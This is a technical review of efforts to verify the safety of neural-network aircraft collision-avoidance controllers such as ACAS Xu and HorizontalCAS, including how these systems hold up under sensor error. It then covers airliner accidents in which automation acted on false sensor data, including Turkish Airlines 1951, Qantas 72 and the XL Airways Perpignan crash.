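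In a much simplified example, the intruder flies level, the ownship can climb at 25 ft/s, and the two will lose horizontal separation in 10 seconds. The ownship can gain 250 ft in that time. If it starts 100 ft below the intruder, it ends up 150 ft above, outside the 100 ft that defines an NMAC, so "climb" belongs to the envelope. If it starts 200 ft below, it ends up only 50 ft above, so "climb" does not belong. A real envelope also has to allow for the time an aircraft takes to reach its climb rate and for what happens afterwards.

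Given an envelope, a theorem prover deals with the aircraft's motion once, and a network verifier then only has to show that the network always picks an allowed action. This is an open-loop property of the kind Reluplex can handle. In 2017, Katz and colleagues suggested combining Reluplex with the work of Jeannin's group, and *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* applies such a combination to networks that issue climb and descend advisories. A proof of this kind covers unlimited time, whereas most closed-loop tools cover only a fixed number of steps.

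However, the division depends on exact inputs. Jeannin and colleagues analysed a table-based controller, and the later work mostly concerns vertical advisories, so neither establishes whether the 45 networks that issue turn advisories avoid collisions.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that they do. Their assumptions were generous:

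- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed and changes heading only as advised.
- It follows every advisory immediately, at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.
- There is no sensor noise, so the networks receive the true state.

They also checked for collisions only once a second. As they point out, a real system has to cope with manoeuvring intruders, slow pilots and noisy sensors, but it should at least be safe when none of these is present.

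Searching forwards from every possible starting position would be very expensive, so the method starts from the collisions. It works as follows.

1. **Round the state.** Before a network runs, a preprocessing step rounds the relative position of the aircraft, their speeds and the ownship's heading to a grid. This is called quantisation. The first grid had steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees. The networks can now receive only a finite number of different inputs, and the verifier can simply run them on each one without analysing their layers.
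2. **Divide up the collisions.** By symmetry, the intruder can always sit at the origin and fly east. The first grid divided the possible collisions into 4 cells of position, 11 and 12 ranges of speed for the two aircraft, and 240 headings. Each combination has 5 possible last advisories and 2 cases for vertical motion, which makes 1,267,200 cells.
3. **Step back one second.** For each cell, the program calculates exactly which states one second earlier could have led there, given the last advisory.
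4. **Discard the impossible.** It runs the networks on the grid points in that earlier set. If a network would have issued a different advisory at some point, the path through that point cannot occur.
5. **Repeat.** The search stops when no earlier states are left, in which case the cell is safe, or when it reaches a state more than 60,760 ft from the intruder, where the system is not yet active. A path from there to a collision is a failure of the rounded system.
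6. **Replay the failure.** The program runs the same encounter on the original networks, without rounding. If no collision occurs, it halves one of the grid steps and tries again.

As an example of step 4, suppose two aircraft are flying head-on at 600 ft/s each, they are 200 ft apart, and the last advisory was clear of conflict. One second earlier they were 1,400 ft apart. If the network would have output strong left at that point, this path could not have led to the collision, so the program drops it.

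The attempted proof failed because the search found collisions, usually in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. Replaying these cases with the original networks also produced collisions.

In one of these encounters, a slow ownship cannot get out of the way of a fast intruder in time, even though the networks issue a turn command as soon as the intruder comes within range. A longer range might fix this. In another, the networks cause a collision that would not have happened with the system switched off. The intruder is overtaking from behind, and the ownship is already moving clear of its path when the networks issue a turn command that brings it back.

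Another collision occurs at the end of an encounter lasting 159 seconds. A few seconds before impact, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, just as the bearing θ jumps from −π to π. Both values mean "directly behind", so the network's input jumps even though the model's sensors are perfect and the true direction changes smoothly. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

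These counterexamples are strong evidence because they arise under such favourable assumptions that neither a noisy bearing nor a slow pilot can explain them. Earlier simulations with noise had put the probability of an NMAC at about 10⁻⁴, but could not show whether the noise or the logic was responsible. The counterexamples do not show that collisions would be frequent, or that the standardised ACAS Xu has the same fault, since all these results concern the early prototype.

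### What held for fast aircraft

Because many of the failures involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran tried again with only ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s and halved the grid steps for position and speed. The proof succeeded after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes of computing.

Each favourable assumption narrows what the proof covers. The theorem applies to the networks with the rounding step in front. The original networks can give different advisories for two nearby states that the rounded system treats alike, and Bak and Tran say explicitly that safety of the rounded system does not imply safety of the original. An engineer could install the rounding step in the aircraft so that the theorem would apply to the software in use, though this would slightly worsen performance. The proof also covers only a narrow range of speeds. A speed of 1,000 ft/s is about 590 knots, faster than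 an airliner cruises. When the search covered ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, it found another collision in the original networks, at 964 ft/s.

Bak and Tran's method takes much less computing time than an earlier one. An earlier team needed 227 hours of processor time to prove the closed-loop safety of HCAS, with smaller networks and both speeds fixed. At the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger networks safe in about a minute. However, their method assumes there is no sensor uncertainty, which the earlier method could take into account.

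### What 1.5 million simulations missed

Bak and Tran ran random simulations under the same ideal assumptions to find out whether ordinary testing would have caught the failures. Each batch contained 1.5 million encounters, the number used to evaluate the original system. They ran 100 batches of level encounters and 100 batches of encounters in which the vertical separation was shrinking.

Each batch of level encounters contained about 17 collisions on average, or roughly one in 88,000, so random testing does show that the prototype is unsafe. But nearly all these collisions had a very fast intruder and a very slow ownship, and an engineer who looked only at them would underestimate the range of speeds at which collisions can happen. Across all 150 million level encounters, no collision involved an intruder slower than 928 ft/s, while the backward search found a collision with an intruder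 flying at 390 ft/s. The fastest ownship to collide in the level simulations flew at 452 ft/s, compared with 882 ft/s in the search.

Simulation found far fewer collisions when vertical separation was shrinking, because the aircraft also have to reach the same altitude at the right moment. It found 0.07 per batch, or about seven in 150 million runs. None involved an ownship faster than 343 ft/s, so simulation had found nothing close to the collision at 964 ft/s.

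The simulations drew speeds and headings uniformly from the whole operating range. Real traffic is not distributed that way, so the rates do not indicate the risk in service. Designers usually compare the number of NMACs in simulated traffic with and without the system. A system can greatly reduce that number and still occasionally cause a collision that would not otherwise have happened, as in the overtaking case.

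### Closed-loop benchmarks since 2022

Rounding suits a controller with few inputs, and researchers also want general tools that can handle the original networks. To measure progress, *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) turned the problem into eight test cases, T1 to T8. In T1, only the intruder's starting position varies. Later cases let more variables change, and in T8 the intruder's position, its heading and both aircraft's speeds can all vary. The standard versions keep the ideal assumptions, including exact sensing.

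In a million random simulations of T8, the collision rate for level flight was 0.0008 per cent, or 8 per million, which is close to the 11 per million that follows from Bak and Tran's figures. When the intruder turned steadily, the rate rose to between 0.04 and 0.06 per cent, 50 to 75 times higher. The low rate therefore depended heavily on the assumption that the intruder flies straight. Sheikhi and Bak thought that full verification of T8 was beyond the tools of the time.

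Since then, most progress has come on other systems. ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of verification tools, has a category for physical systems with neural-network controllers. Its 2026 report, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues), covers four tools applied to 12 benchmarks. The most recent detailed comparison, *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), uses the 12 test instances from the 2025 round, which include cruise control, a quadrotor and spacecraft docking, but no ACAS Xu case.

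The program CLIPPER computes a set that contains every state the system can reach at each step, and checks it against the unsafe states. If the set is too loose to decide, the program splits it, or splits on a node of the network as Reluplex does, and computes tighter bounds for each part. CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 instances, and the best older tool solved 8. Four of those 10 have false specifications, and for them the task was only to compute the reachable sets. CLIPPER certified six of the eight instances with true specifications and failed on the quadrotor and the spacecraft.

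That is real progress, but it is hard to say how much would carry over to T8. The instances run for at most 50 steps, whereas the collision with the jumping bearing took 159, and ACAS Xu switches between networks along the way. The benchmarks, too, assume exact inputs. In the definition Akinwande and colleagues use, the controller computes its command u(x) directly from the true state x. Disturbances can push the vehicle off course, but there is no separate measurement y or estimate x̂ that could be wrong.

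## What happens to the ACAS Xu proofs when the inputs carry error

The simplest way to bring sensor error into a proof about a neural network is to ask whether a small change in the inputs can change the advisory. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same advisory for every input x′ that satisfies

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ

The expression on the left is the largest difference between x and x′ in any single input, so all five inputs may be wrong at once, each by up to δ. If a network is robust at the estimate x̂, and the true state is within δ of x̂, the network gives the same advisory it would give with perfect sensors.

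The Reluplex paper examines one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks at five arbitrary points. At three of them, it proves that the advisory stays the same even for δ = 0.1, the largest value tested. At the other two, it proves robustness for δ = 0.025, but the advisory can change for δ = 0.05. Proofs for larger δ took much longer. At one point, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

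A single δ for inputs measured in feet, radians and feet per second makes sense only if the inputs are first put on a common scale. In raw units, δ = 0.1 would allow an error of about an inch in range but almost 6 degrees in bearing. The values in the table are based on the assumption that δ is a fraction of each input's full span, taken as about 60,000 ft for range and 360 degrees for bearing.

| δ | Error in range | Error in bearing | Points proved robust |
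|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 600 ft | 3.6° | 5 of 5 |
| 0.025 | 1,500 ft | 9° | 5 of 5 |
| 0.05 | 3,000 ft | 18° | 3 of 5 |
| 0.1 | 6,000 ft | 36° | 3 of 5 |

On that scale, all five points tolerate a bearing error of 5 degrees. This is encouraging, but robustness at individual points is far from enough to show that an encounter is safe.

### Why a robust network can still be unsafe

Robustness means that the advisory stays the same, whether or not it is correct. A network that always outputs "clear of conflict" is robust at every point for every δ, even though it never prevents a collision.

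A useful network also cannot be robust everywhere, because a tiny input error can switch its output near any boundary where the best advisory changes. An encounter crosses such a boundary when the system first alerts. The switch may be harmless if it is from weak left to strong left, but may not be if it is from strong left to strong right.

The tests also held the choice of network fixed. That choice depends partly on τ, so an altitude error can send accurate horizontal data to the wrong network.

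Reluplex can in principle check a global version of robustness, which requires the scores to stay close for every pair of nearby inputs. To do this, it has to analyse two copies of the network over the whole input space, and its developers managed this only for small networks. Even a global proof would cover only single evaluations of the network, whereas an error that delays a turn by one second also changes every later state of the encounter.

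### Following every possible encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, analysed the closed loop for HorizontalCAS (HCAS), the simplified system for turn advisories, and VerticalCAS (VCAS), its counterpart for climb and descend advisories. In HCAS, the ownship always flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s, so each of the system's 40 networks has only three inputs: the intruder's relative position in two dimensions and its relative heading.

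The method divides the space of these inputs into 74.1 million cells, with smaller cells near a collision. For each cell and each network, the verifier ReluVal finds every advisory the network could give somewhere in the cell. This required 14.8 billion queries. The method then assumes that any of those advisories could occur at any point in the cell, computes the region where the aircraft could be one second later, and marks every cell that region touches as reachable.

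The analysis starts 80 seconds before the aircraft lose vertical separation, with every cell marked as reachable. It repeats the one-second step until an NMAC becomes reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing. At each step it also adds the cells at the edge of sensor range, in case a new intruder arrives there. For HorizontalCAS with exact sensing, the set stopped changing 115 seconds after the loss of vertical separation, and no reachable state had the aircraft closer than 1,046 ft. An NMAC requires a separation of less than 500 ft, so this proved the system safe for unlimited time.

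The proof assumes that the intruder flies straight and that the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate. When Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed the turn rates slightly, an NMAC became reachable. They retrained the networks to alert more readily, and the new networks passed with a tolerance of 0.2 degrees per second. The method also failed when both aircraft had the same speed. They point out that it cannot guarantee safety against an intruder that manoeuvres as well as the ownship, because such an intruder could chase the ownship into an NMAC.

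### Adding a position error of 5 per cent

To model sensor error, Julian and Kochenderfer enlarged each cell before using ReluVal to find which advisories were possible. They moved each cell's boundaries outwards by 5 per cent of the range to its centre, so for a cell 10,000 ft away, the network might receive a position up to 500 ft outside the cell in either horizontal direction. The aircraft still moved according to their true positions.

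This error model is fairly demanding because the error can take any value within the bound and can change every second, so the model covers a constant bias as well as random noise. But it applies only to position, and relative heading, both speeds and τ remain exact.

Finding the possible advisories took roughly 100 times as long as the original computation, which needed 227 hours of processor time. That suggests about 20,000 hours. The proof then failed because many of the enlarged cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory had been, so the analysis had to allow for a network that keeps reversing its advice until the aircraft meet.

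Turn reversals are dangerous because they leave the ownship closer to its original path. At 200 ft/s, a strong turn of 3.5 degrees per second held for ten seconds moves the ownship about 590 ft sideways. If the turn changes direction every second, the ownship moves only about 60 ft sideways in those ten seconds, while a head-on intruder gets 3,850 ft closer.

The result does not establish that HorizontalCAS is unsafe with noisy sensors. The cells marked as reachable usually include many states that the system cannot reach, so an NMAC among them may not be one that could actually occur. Julian and Kochenderfer make this point about their VerticalCAS results, and it applies equally here. Proving that the system is unsafe would require finding a specific encounter and sequence of errors that ends in an NMAC when replayed on the networks, as Bak and Tran did for exact inputs. Julian and Kochenderfer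 report no such encounter for HorizontalCAS.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019), describes how the extra states arise. Suppose cells are 100 ft wide and an intruder is moving away at 40 ft/s. If it starts between 500 and 600 ft away, it will be between 540 and 640 ft away a second later. That interval overlaps the original cell, so the program marks the whole cell as reachable again, including the part at 500 ft. This happens at every step, so the program never establishes that the intruder leaves. Cells 20 ft wide would solve the problem, but in three dimensions there would be 125 times as many.

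Julian and Kochenderfer propose to penalise reversals more heavily when computing the cost table, or to add a rule during flight that prevents repeated reversals. They give no results for either remedy with position error, but they tested the second on VerticalCAS with a pilot who may respond up to three seconds late. Without the rule, many NMACs were reachable. For example, the system might advise a descent while the pilot was still following older advice to climb. Once the pilot had climbed past the intruder, the system reversed its advice. With the rule, the system had to keep its previous advisory instead of reversing a second time, and no NMAC was reachable.

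The rule would probably help with position error too, since it removes the endless alternation that made the proof fail. But if a bad measurement causes the one permitted reversal, the system cannot change direction again when better data arrive.

### Bounding the probability of a collision

Reachability analysis treats a one-in-a-billion sequence of events in the same way as a common one. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, instead calculated an upper bound on the probability of an NMAC for VerticalCAS networks. They again divided the inputs into cells and found the possible advisories in each. For a cell c, the bound is

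P(c) = max over a of Σ pᵢ · Pᵢ

Here a is any advisory the network could give in the cell, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th way the aircraft might respond, and Pᵢ is the highest bound among the cells the response could lead to. Cells in which an NMAC has already occurred have P = 1.

Suppose the system advises a climb, and only the ownship's response is uncertain. In the model, the ownship climbs moderately with probability 0.5, climbs harder with probability 0.3, and accelerates downwards with probability 0.2. If the worst cells these responses lead to have bounds of 0.01, 0 and 0.20 respectively, the bound for the current cell is 0.005 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.045, most of which comes from the case where the pilot accelerates downwards against the advice.

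The first calculations gave bounds too close to 1 to be useful. Katz and colleagues obtained better bounds by splitting cells where the advisory changed or where the next cells differed greatly in risk. In a simplified version with the intruder's vertical rate fixed, the bound fell to 0.0268. The full analysis took about ten days on nine processor cores. It proved that, 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the probability of an NMAC is below 0.0473 if both are in level flight and below 0.0605 in any starting state.

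The 6 per cent chance is an upper bound for the worst starting state, calculated with a deliberately pessimistic pilot model, rather than an estimate of actual risk. The calculation includes uncertainty in how the pilot and the intruder accelerate, but it leaves out sensor error because the network always receives the true state. Independent measurement noise could probably be added as further weighted outcomes. Errors that persist from one second to the next would be harder to include, because the model would need extra variables to track them, and the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

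Simulations can easily include persistent errors, since a program can add any error it can generate. But the figure of about 10⁻⁴ from noisy simulations of the ACAS Xu prototype is not comparable with the bound of 0.0605, because it is an average over simulated encounters for a different system. It is also an estimate, whose accuracy depends on how closely the simulated encounters and noise resemble real ones.

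In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues combine noise with formal verification for the ACAS Xu networks themselves. They add Gaussian noise to the intruder's measured position, use one tool to find the advisories the networks could give, and use another, Verse, to follow the aircraft over time. The guarantee is limited because they choose the mean and variance of the noise arbitrarily. It is also partly statistical, because Verse estimates from simulated runs how quickly nearby trajectories spread apart.

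### Searching for the worst sequence of errors

Random noise rarely produces the most harmful sequence of errors. The Hamilton-Jacobi method introduced earlier searches for that sequence directly. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* writes the estimate as x̂ = x + e and lets the error e take any value within a bound at every moment. The method works backwards from the unsafe states to find every starting state from which some sequence of errors leads to failure.

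Its case studies are a taxiing aircraft and a rover, not ACAS Xu. For comparison, a program ran 10,000 simulations of the rover from each starting state on a grid, with random errors within the bound, and recorded the worst outcome for each state. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi method found. This is a reason for caution about the figure of 10⁻⁴, although simulation can estimate an average risk accurately even when it misses some of the worst cases.

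When a controller is simple enough to analyse exactly, the method also produces the sequence of errors that causes a failure. An engineer can replay that sequence, which removes the ambiguity that remains for HorizontalCAS. For a neural network, the method has to use bounds on the output, so a failed proof is again inconclusive. The method was still more precise than NNV 2.0, an established verification tool, in a test with a neural-network rover controller. The region that NNV 2.0 marked as potentially unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large.

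In the taxiing study, a neural network estimates the aircraft's position on the runway from camera images. The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the network's errors stay within certain bounds, which covered 99.68 per cent of the errors observed on simulated test images. That percentage applies to individual images, not to whole taxi runs. If the camera took one image per second and the errors were independent, all 20 images would stay within the bounds in only about 94 per cent of runs. The theorem does not cover the other 6 per cent, though many of them would probably end safely.

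### Allowing for error during flight

Drone operators also need detect-and-avoid systems, which alert well before a collision is close and account for sensor error while running. The US standard for these systems, DO-365B, warns that simple predictions from measured positions and velocities perform unacceptably. Its reference design shifts the measured position and velocity by multiples of their standard deviations, runs the alerting algorithm on each variation, and uses the worst result. A single bad variation can therefore trigger an alert, whereas ACAS X takes a weighted average over possible states.

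To limit false alarms, the system can wait until m of the last n checks call for an alert. A larger m rejects more false alarms but delays real alerts. The standard limits that delay. When an intruder turns suddenly towards the ownship, the system must issue the alert within 5 seconds of the intruder entering the hazard zone.

In *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation for Detect and Avoid Systems*, Theunissen tested a prototype that combines these techniques with thresholds adapted to each sensor. The tests used 302 simulated encounters that require an alert and 84 that must not produce one. Theunissen compared the prototype with two simple systems, one that alerts only when it predicts an intruder inside the hazard zone and one with a wider threshold.

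| Sensor and system | Late or missed alerts | Early alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B, hazard-zone threshold | 11.9% | 0% | 4.8% |
| ADS-B, wider threshold | 3.6% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| ADS-B, prototype | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| Transponder, hazard-zone threshold | 10.6% | 7.9% | 27.3% |
| Transponder, wider threshold | 5.3% | 23.5% | 35.7% |
| Transponder, prototype | 4.0% | 3.6% | 28.6% |

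The prototype does much better than widening the threshold, particularly with ADS-B. With transponder replies, more than a quarter of the encounters that should produce no alert still produce one, because the tracker's estimate of the intruder's velocity is poor. Theunissen configured the prototype using simulations of the standard's test encounters, so results on new encounters might be worse.

The standard also contains a practical example of the boundary problem that limits local robustness. It allows ACAS Xu to fail particular test encounters, partly because some of them place the aircraft so close to an alerting boundary that noise can determine whether the system passes.

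The test data include realistic kinds of error. ADS-B errors persist for minutes, and each transponder encounter has its own constant range bias and random jitter. But checking a limited number of shifted states proves nothing about the states between them, and testing a few hundred encounters cannot establish how the system behaves in all others.

### Stuck, missing and invented tracks

All these error models describe a working sensor that measures a real intruder somewhat inaccurately. They soon fail to cover the error from a stuck track. Suppose HorizontalCAS is tracking a head-on intruder at 10,000 ft when the track freezes. The aircraft close at 385 ft/s, so the error exceeds the 5 per cent allowance within 1.5 seconds. After 20 seconds the intruder is 2,300 ft away, but the network still receives 10,000 ft.

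Widening the bound would not help. The bound would have to exceed 300 per cent of range to include an error of 7,700 ft at a true range of 2,300 ft. The network's input could then place the intruder almost anywhere, and nearly every advisory would be possible in nearly every cell. No controller can reliably choose the right turn with so little information, so the proof would fail for any network.

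A probabilistic noise model that treats successive errors as independent gives almost no probability to a track that drifts steadily further from the truth for 20 seconds, so simulations will practically never generate one. An engineer can add frozen tracks to a simulation, but then has to decide how often they occur. Shifting the measured state by its standard deviation does not solve the problem either, because ADS-B accuracy figures come from the same aircraft as the position, so a false broadcast can include a high accuracy rating.

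Reachability analysis can cover one serious fault, a track that appears late. Julian and Kochenderfer proved HorizontalCAS safe if it begins responding while the intruder is still outside a circle that extends 11,600 ft ahead of the ownship and 2,000 ft behind it. With a circle extending only 10,000 ft ahead, an NMAC was reachable. The larger circle therefore limits how long a track may be missing at the start of an encounter, provided the track is exact once it appears.

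The models do not cover invented tracks, meaning tracks of aircraft that do not exist. The error x̂ − x is undefined because there is no true state x, and a theorem about separation from such an aircraft rules out no real collision. The danger is that the ownship turns away from the false track and into the path of a real aircraft. The HorizontalCAS model cannot represent this because it contains only the ownship and one intruder.

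## Airliner automation acting on failed sensors before the 737 MAX

The error models for ACAS Xu leave out frozen and invented sensor values, but automation on airliners in service has received both. The table lists six such events, ordered by how the fault got past the design's safeguards.

| Flight | False data | Response of the automation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish Airlines 1951, 2009 | One radio altimeter read −8 ft | Cut thrust to idle | Stall on approach, 9 killed |
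| Qantas 72, 2008 | One of three angle-of-attack (AoA) channels spiked to 50.6° | Pitched the nose down | At least 119 injured |
| XL Airways Germany 888T, 2008 | Two of three AoA vanes froze | Did not prevent a stall | 7 killed |
| Lufthansa 1829, 2014 | Two of three AoA vanes froze | Pitched the nose down | Lost 4,000 ft, landed safely |
| Malaysia Airlines 124, 2005 | A failed accelerometer gave high values | Pitched the nose up | Came close to a stall, landed safely |
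| Air France 447, 2009 | Iced pitot probes gave conflicting airspeeds | Handed control to the crew | Stall, 228 killed |

The Malaysia Airlines flight was the only one on which investigators found that the software departed from its design. On the other flights, the software did what its designers had specified, although on Qantas 72 that specification had a gap. The false data on Qantas 72 led to injuries before the pilots could intervene, but in the three fatal accidents the sensor fault was one of several causes, along with the crew's actions.

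### An altimeter with no cross-check

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter showed a height of −8 ft. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, reduced power as if the aircraft were in the last phase of its landing.

The autothrottle has a "retard flare" mode that brings the engines to idle just before touchdown. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, this mode normally engages only below 27 ft and if other conditions hold, such as flaps at position 15 or beyond. The crew had already extended the flaps and the left altimeter read −8 ft, which satisfied the rule. The autothrottle did not compare this reading with the one from the right altimeter. MCAS on the 737 MAX would later depend on a single reading in a similar way.

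The autopilot, meanwhile, was still following the radio beam that marks the descent path to the runway. With the engines at idle, the aircraft would have sunk below that path, so the autopilot raised the nose to stay on it, and the speed fell until the aircraft stalled. Each system responded appropriately to its own inputs. A proof that the autopilot tracks the beam accurately could have been correct throughout the approach, because the autopilot did track the beam, even though doing so reduced the airspeed.

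Dekker (2023), in a human-factors report published by the Board, notes that the cockpit had no failure flag or warning for the altimeter, and nothing to distinguish this mode from other uses of idle thrust. The crew had noticed problems with the left altimeter during the descent, but their manuals contained no procedure for such errors, and their training had not taught them enough about the system to see what the problem meant for the autothrottle.

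Nine people died and 120 were injured. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the Board attributed the accident to a "convergence of circumstances". Besides the altimeter, these included air traffic controllers who brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway, and a crew that did not act on signs that it should abandon the approach. The false height explains the loss of thrust, but the aircraft crashed only because several people also missed its falling speed.

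AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say* reports that the flight recorder showed two earlier altimeter problems on the same aircraft. James Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, says that Boeing knew a faulty altimeter could trigger the idle mode in flight but reasoned that the cockpit had more than enough other warnings. If so, the design relied on the crew to catch an altimeter fault instead of assuming that the altimeter would work, and the assumption about the crew also failed.

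Boeing's early response was to remind pilots to monitor their instruments closely in critical phases of flight. The 737 manual already contained an instruction not to use the connected autopilot and autothrottle for approach and landing after a radio altimeter failure. The Board asked Boeing to draw attention to that instruction and to consider whether it should apply to other phases of flight. Such an instruction helps only if the crew recognises that the altimeter has failed.

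### Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 ft from Singapore to Perth when its nose dropped abruptly, throwing almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and 9 crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. In *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the manoeuvre to false values from one of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack (AoA) channels.

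The false values came from an air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), not from the vane. An ADIRU processes air data and inertial measurements and sends the results to other systems. The A330 has three. On this flight, ADIRU 1 intermittently combined the value of one quantity with the label of another, so the flight-control computers sometimes received an unrelated number labelled as angle of attack. The unit marked almost all its faulty inertial data as invalid but sent the faulty air data as valid. The ATSB never established what had triggered the fault.

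The flight-control computers sample the three angles 25 times a second and compare each with the median, the middle of the three values. Two rules apply:

- If any channel differs from the median by more than a set amount for more than one second, the computers ignore that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- If channel 1 or channel 2 differs from the median by more than a set amount, even briefly, the computers hold the last valid angle for 1.2 seconds.

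When neither rule is active, they use the average of channels 1 and 2 and limit how quickly it may change. Airbus did not use the median itself because vanes 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, while vane 1 is on the left. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand vanes can be wrong in the same direction, and the median would be wrong too.

The weak point was the end of the 1.2-second hold. For a single sample the computers accepted the current average without comparing it with the median and without limiting the change. Airbus reproduced the recorded elevator movement in a simulation with these values:

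| Time since first spike began | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Angle used for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Spike lasting less than 1 s | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 s | Second spike, 50.6° | 2.3° | 26°, accepted without a check |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After 1.6 s | Back to normal | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

Neither spike lasted long enough for the one-second rule to exclude ADIRU 1. The limit on the rate of change, which normally suppresses sudden errors, then prolonged this one by letting the angle return to normal only slowly after the spike ended.

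Two automatic functions reacted to the apparent 26°. Stall protection moved the elevators by 4°, and a function that counteracts a tendency to pitch up at high speed added 6°. For about 1.8 seconds the captain's sidestick had no effect on pitch. The aircraft reached 8.4° nose-down and lost 690 ft before it began to climb. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, after a more complicated series of at least four spikes.

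A larger error would have done less harm, contrary to the assumption behind an error bound ε that larger errors are worse. When the average AoA exceeds 30°, the flight controls switch from normal law, their usual mode, to alternate law, a backup mode without high-AoA protection. With channel 2 at 2.3°, a spike of 58° would have pushed the average past 30° and left only the 6° command.

Airbus added the hold after an earlier sensor problem. It had started with the A320's algorithm, but during a test flight of an A340 in December 1991, vanes 2 and 3 were both temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected vane 1, which was right. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm. It judged that 1.2 seconds was the longest the aircraft could rely on an old angle-of-attack value while manoeuvring, so the computers had to take a new value when the hold ended.

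The ATSB calls the result a design limitation. The algorithm met a requirement that the aircraft behave acceptably if one of the three angles ran away, meaning that it steadily rose or fell. The ADIRU manufacturer's analysis of how the unit could fail did not include repeated spikes, and Airbus had concluded that the algorithm could withstand any failure of a single ADIRU. The ATSB thought that engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically examining all types of input in each mode, especially at the transitions between modes. It doubted that automated safety analysis tools would have helped, because they worked from lists of known, fairly simple failures.

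Formal verification probably would have helped if the requirement had been that no sequence of values from one channel may move the angle used for control more than a set distance from the other two. This is an open-loop property of the software. A verifier that may choose any values for channel 1 needs no list of known failures and could find the two-spike pattern as a counterexample. The requirement Airbus actually wrote was about a runaway, and a proof of it would have succeeded and left the flaw in place.

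The event also fell within the regulations. It was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. European guidance allowed between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour for an effect classed as hazardous, the level below catastrophic. A single event gives only a rough estimate of a rate, but a regulator would have found no warning in the service record before 2008.

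Eight days after the accident, Airbus told A330 crews to switch off the affected unit if the same fault appeared. On 27 December 2008, another Qantas A330 developed the fault. Its crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm, and the ADIRU manufacturer committed to improving the unit's self-test.

### Two frozen vanes against one that worked

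According to the ATSB, when Airbus designed the A320 it had identified a different possible failure, in which two channels are wrong by similar amounts and the computers reject the third, correct one. For the A330 and A340, Airbus used the equipment makers' failure data to calculate that the probability of this failure was below one in a billion per flight hour.

Such figures depend heavily on whether the failures are independent. If each of two channels fails once in 100,000 hours, independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if a single cause makes both channels fail, the double failure is at least as likely as that cause, however reliable each channel is on its own. Water and cold caused such double failures on two A320-family aircraft.

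One such aircraft was an A320 at the end of its lease to XL Airways Germany. According to FlightGlobal's report on the French investigation, a maintenance company rinsed the aircraft with water without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered at least two of the three. Three days later, on 27 November 2008, the water froze during a check flight before the aircraft's return to Air New Zealand. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, found that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at 32,000 ft.

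The crew later slowed the aircraft at a fairly low altitude near Perpignan to demonstrate its protection against high angles of attack. An aircraft's angle of attack must increase as it slows in level flight, but the two frozen sensors still showed the cruise angle, and the protection never activated. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board. SKYbrary's *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, an entry in an online aviation safety library, attributes the missing protection to the two blocked sensors.

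The pilots were slowing this aircraft on purpose, and the sensor fault removed a safeguard they were relying on rather than pushing the aircraft towards a stall. *Hands across the sea* (2011), a paper about the investigation, stresses that the crew was demonstrating the protection rather than checking it. Unlike a demonstration, a check has to allow for the protection failing, for example by setting a minimum speed at which the pilots recover whether or not it has worked. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the BEA's final report also cited the crew's lack of training and experience in check flights.

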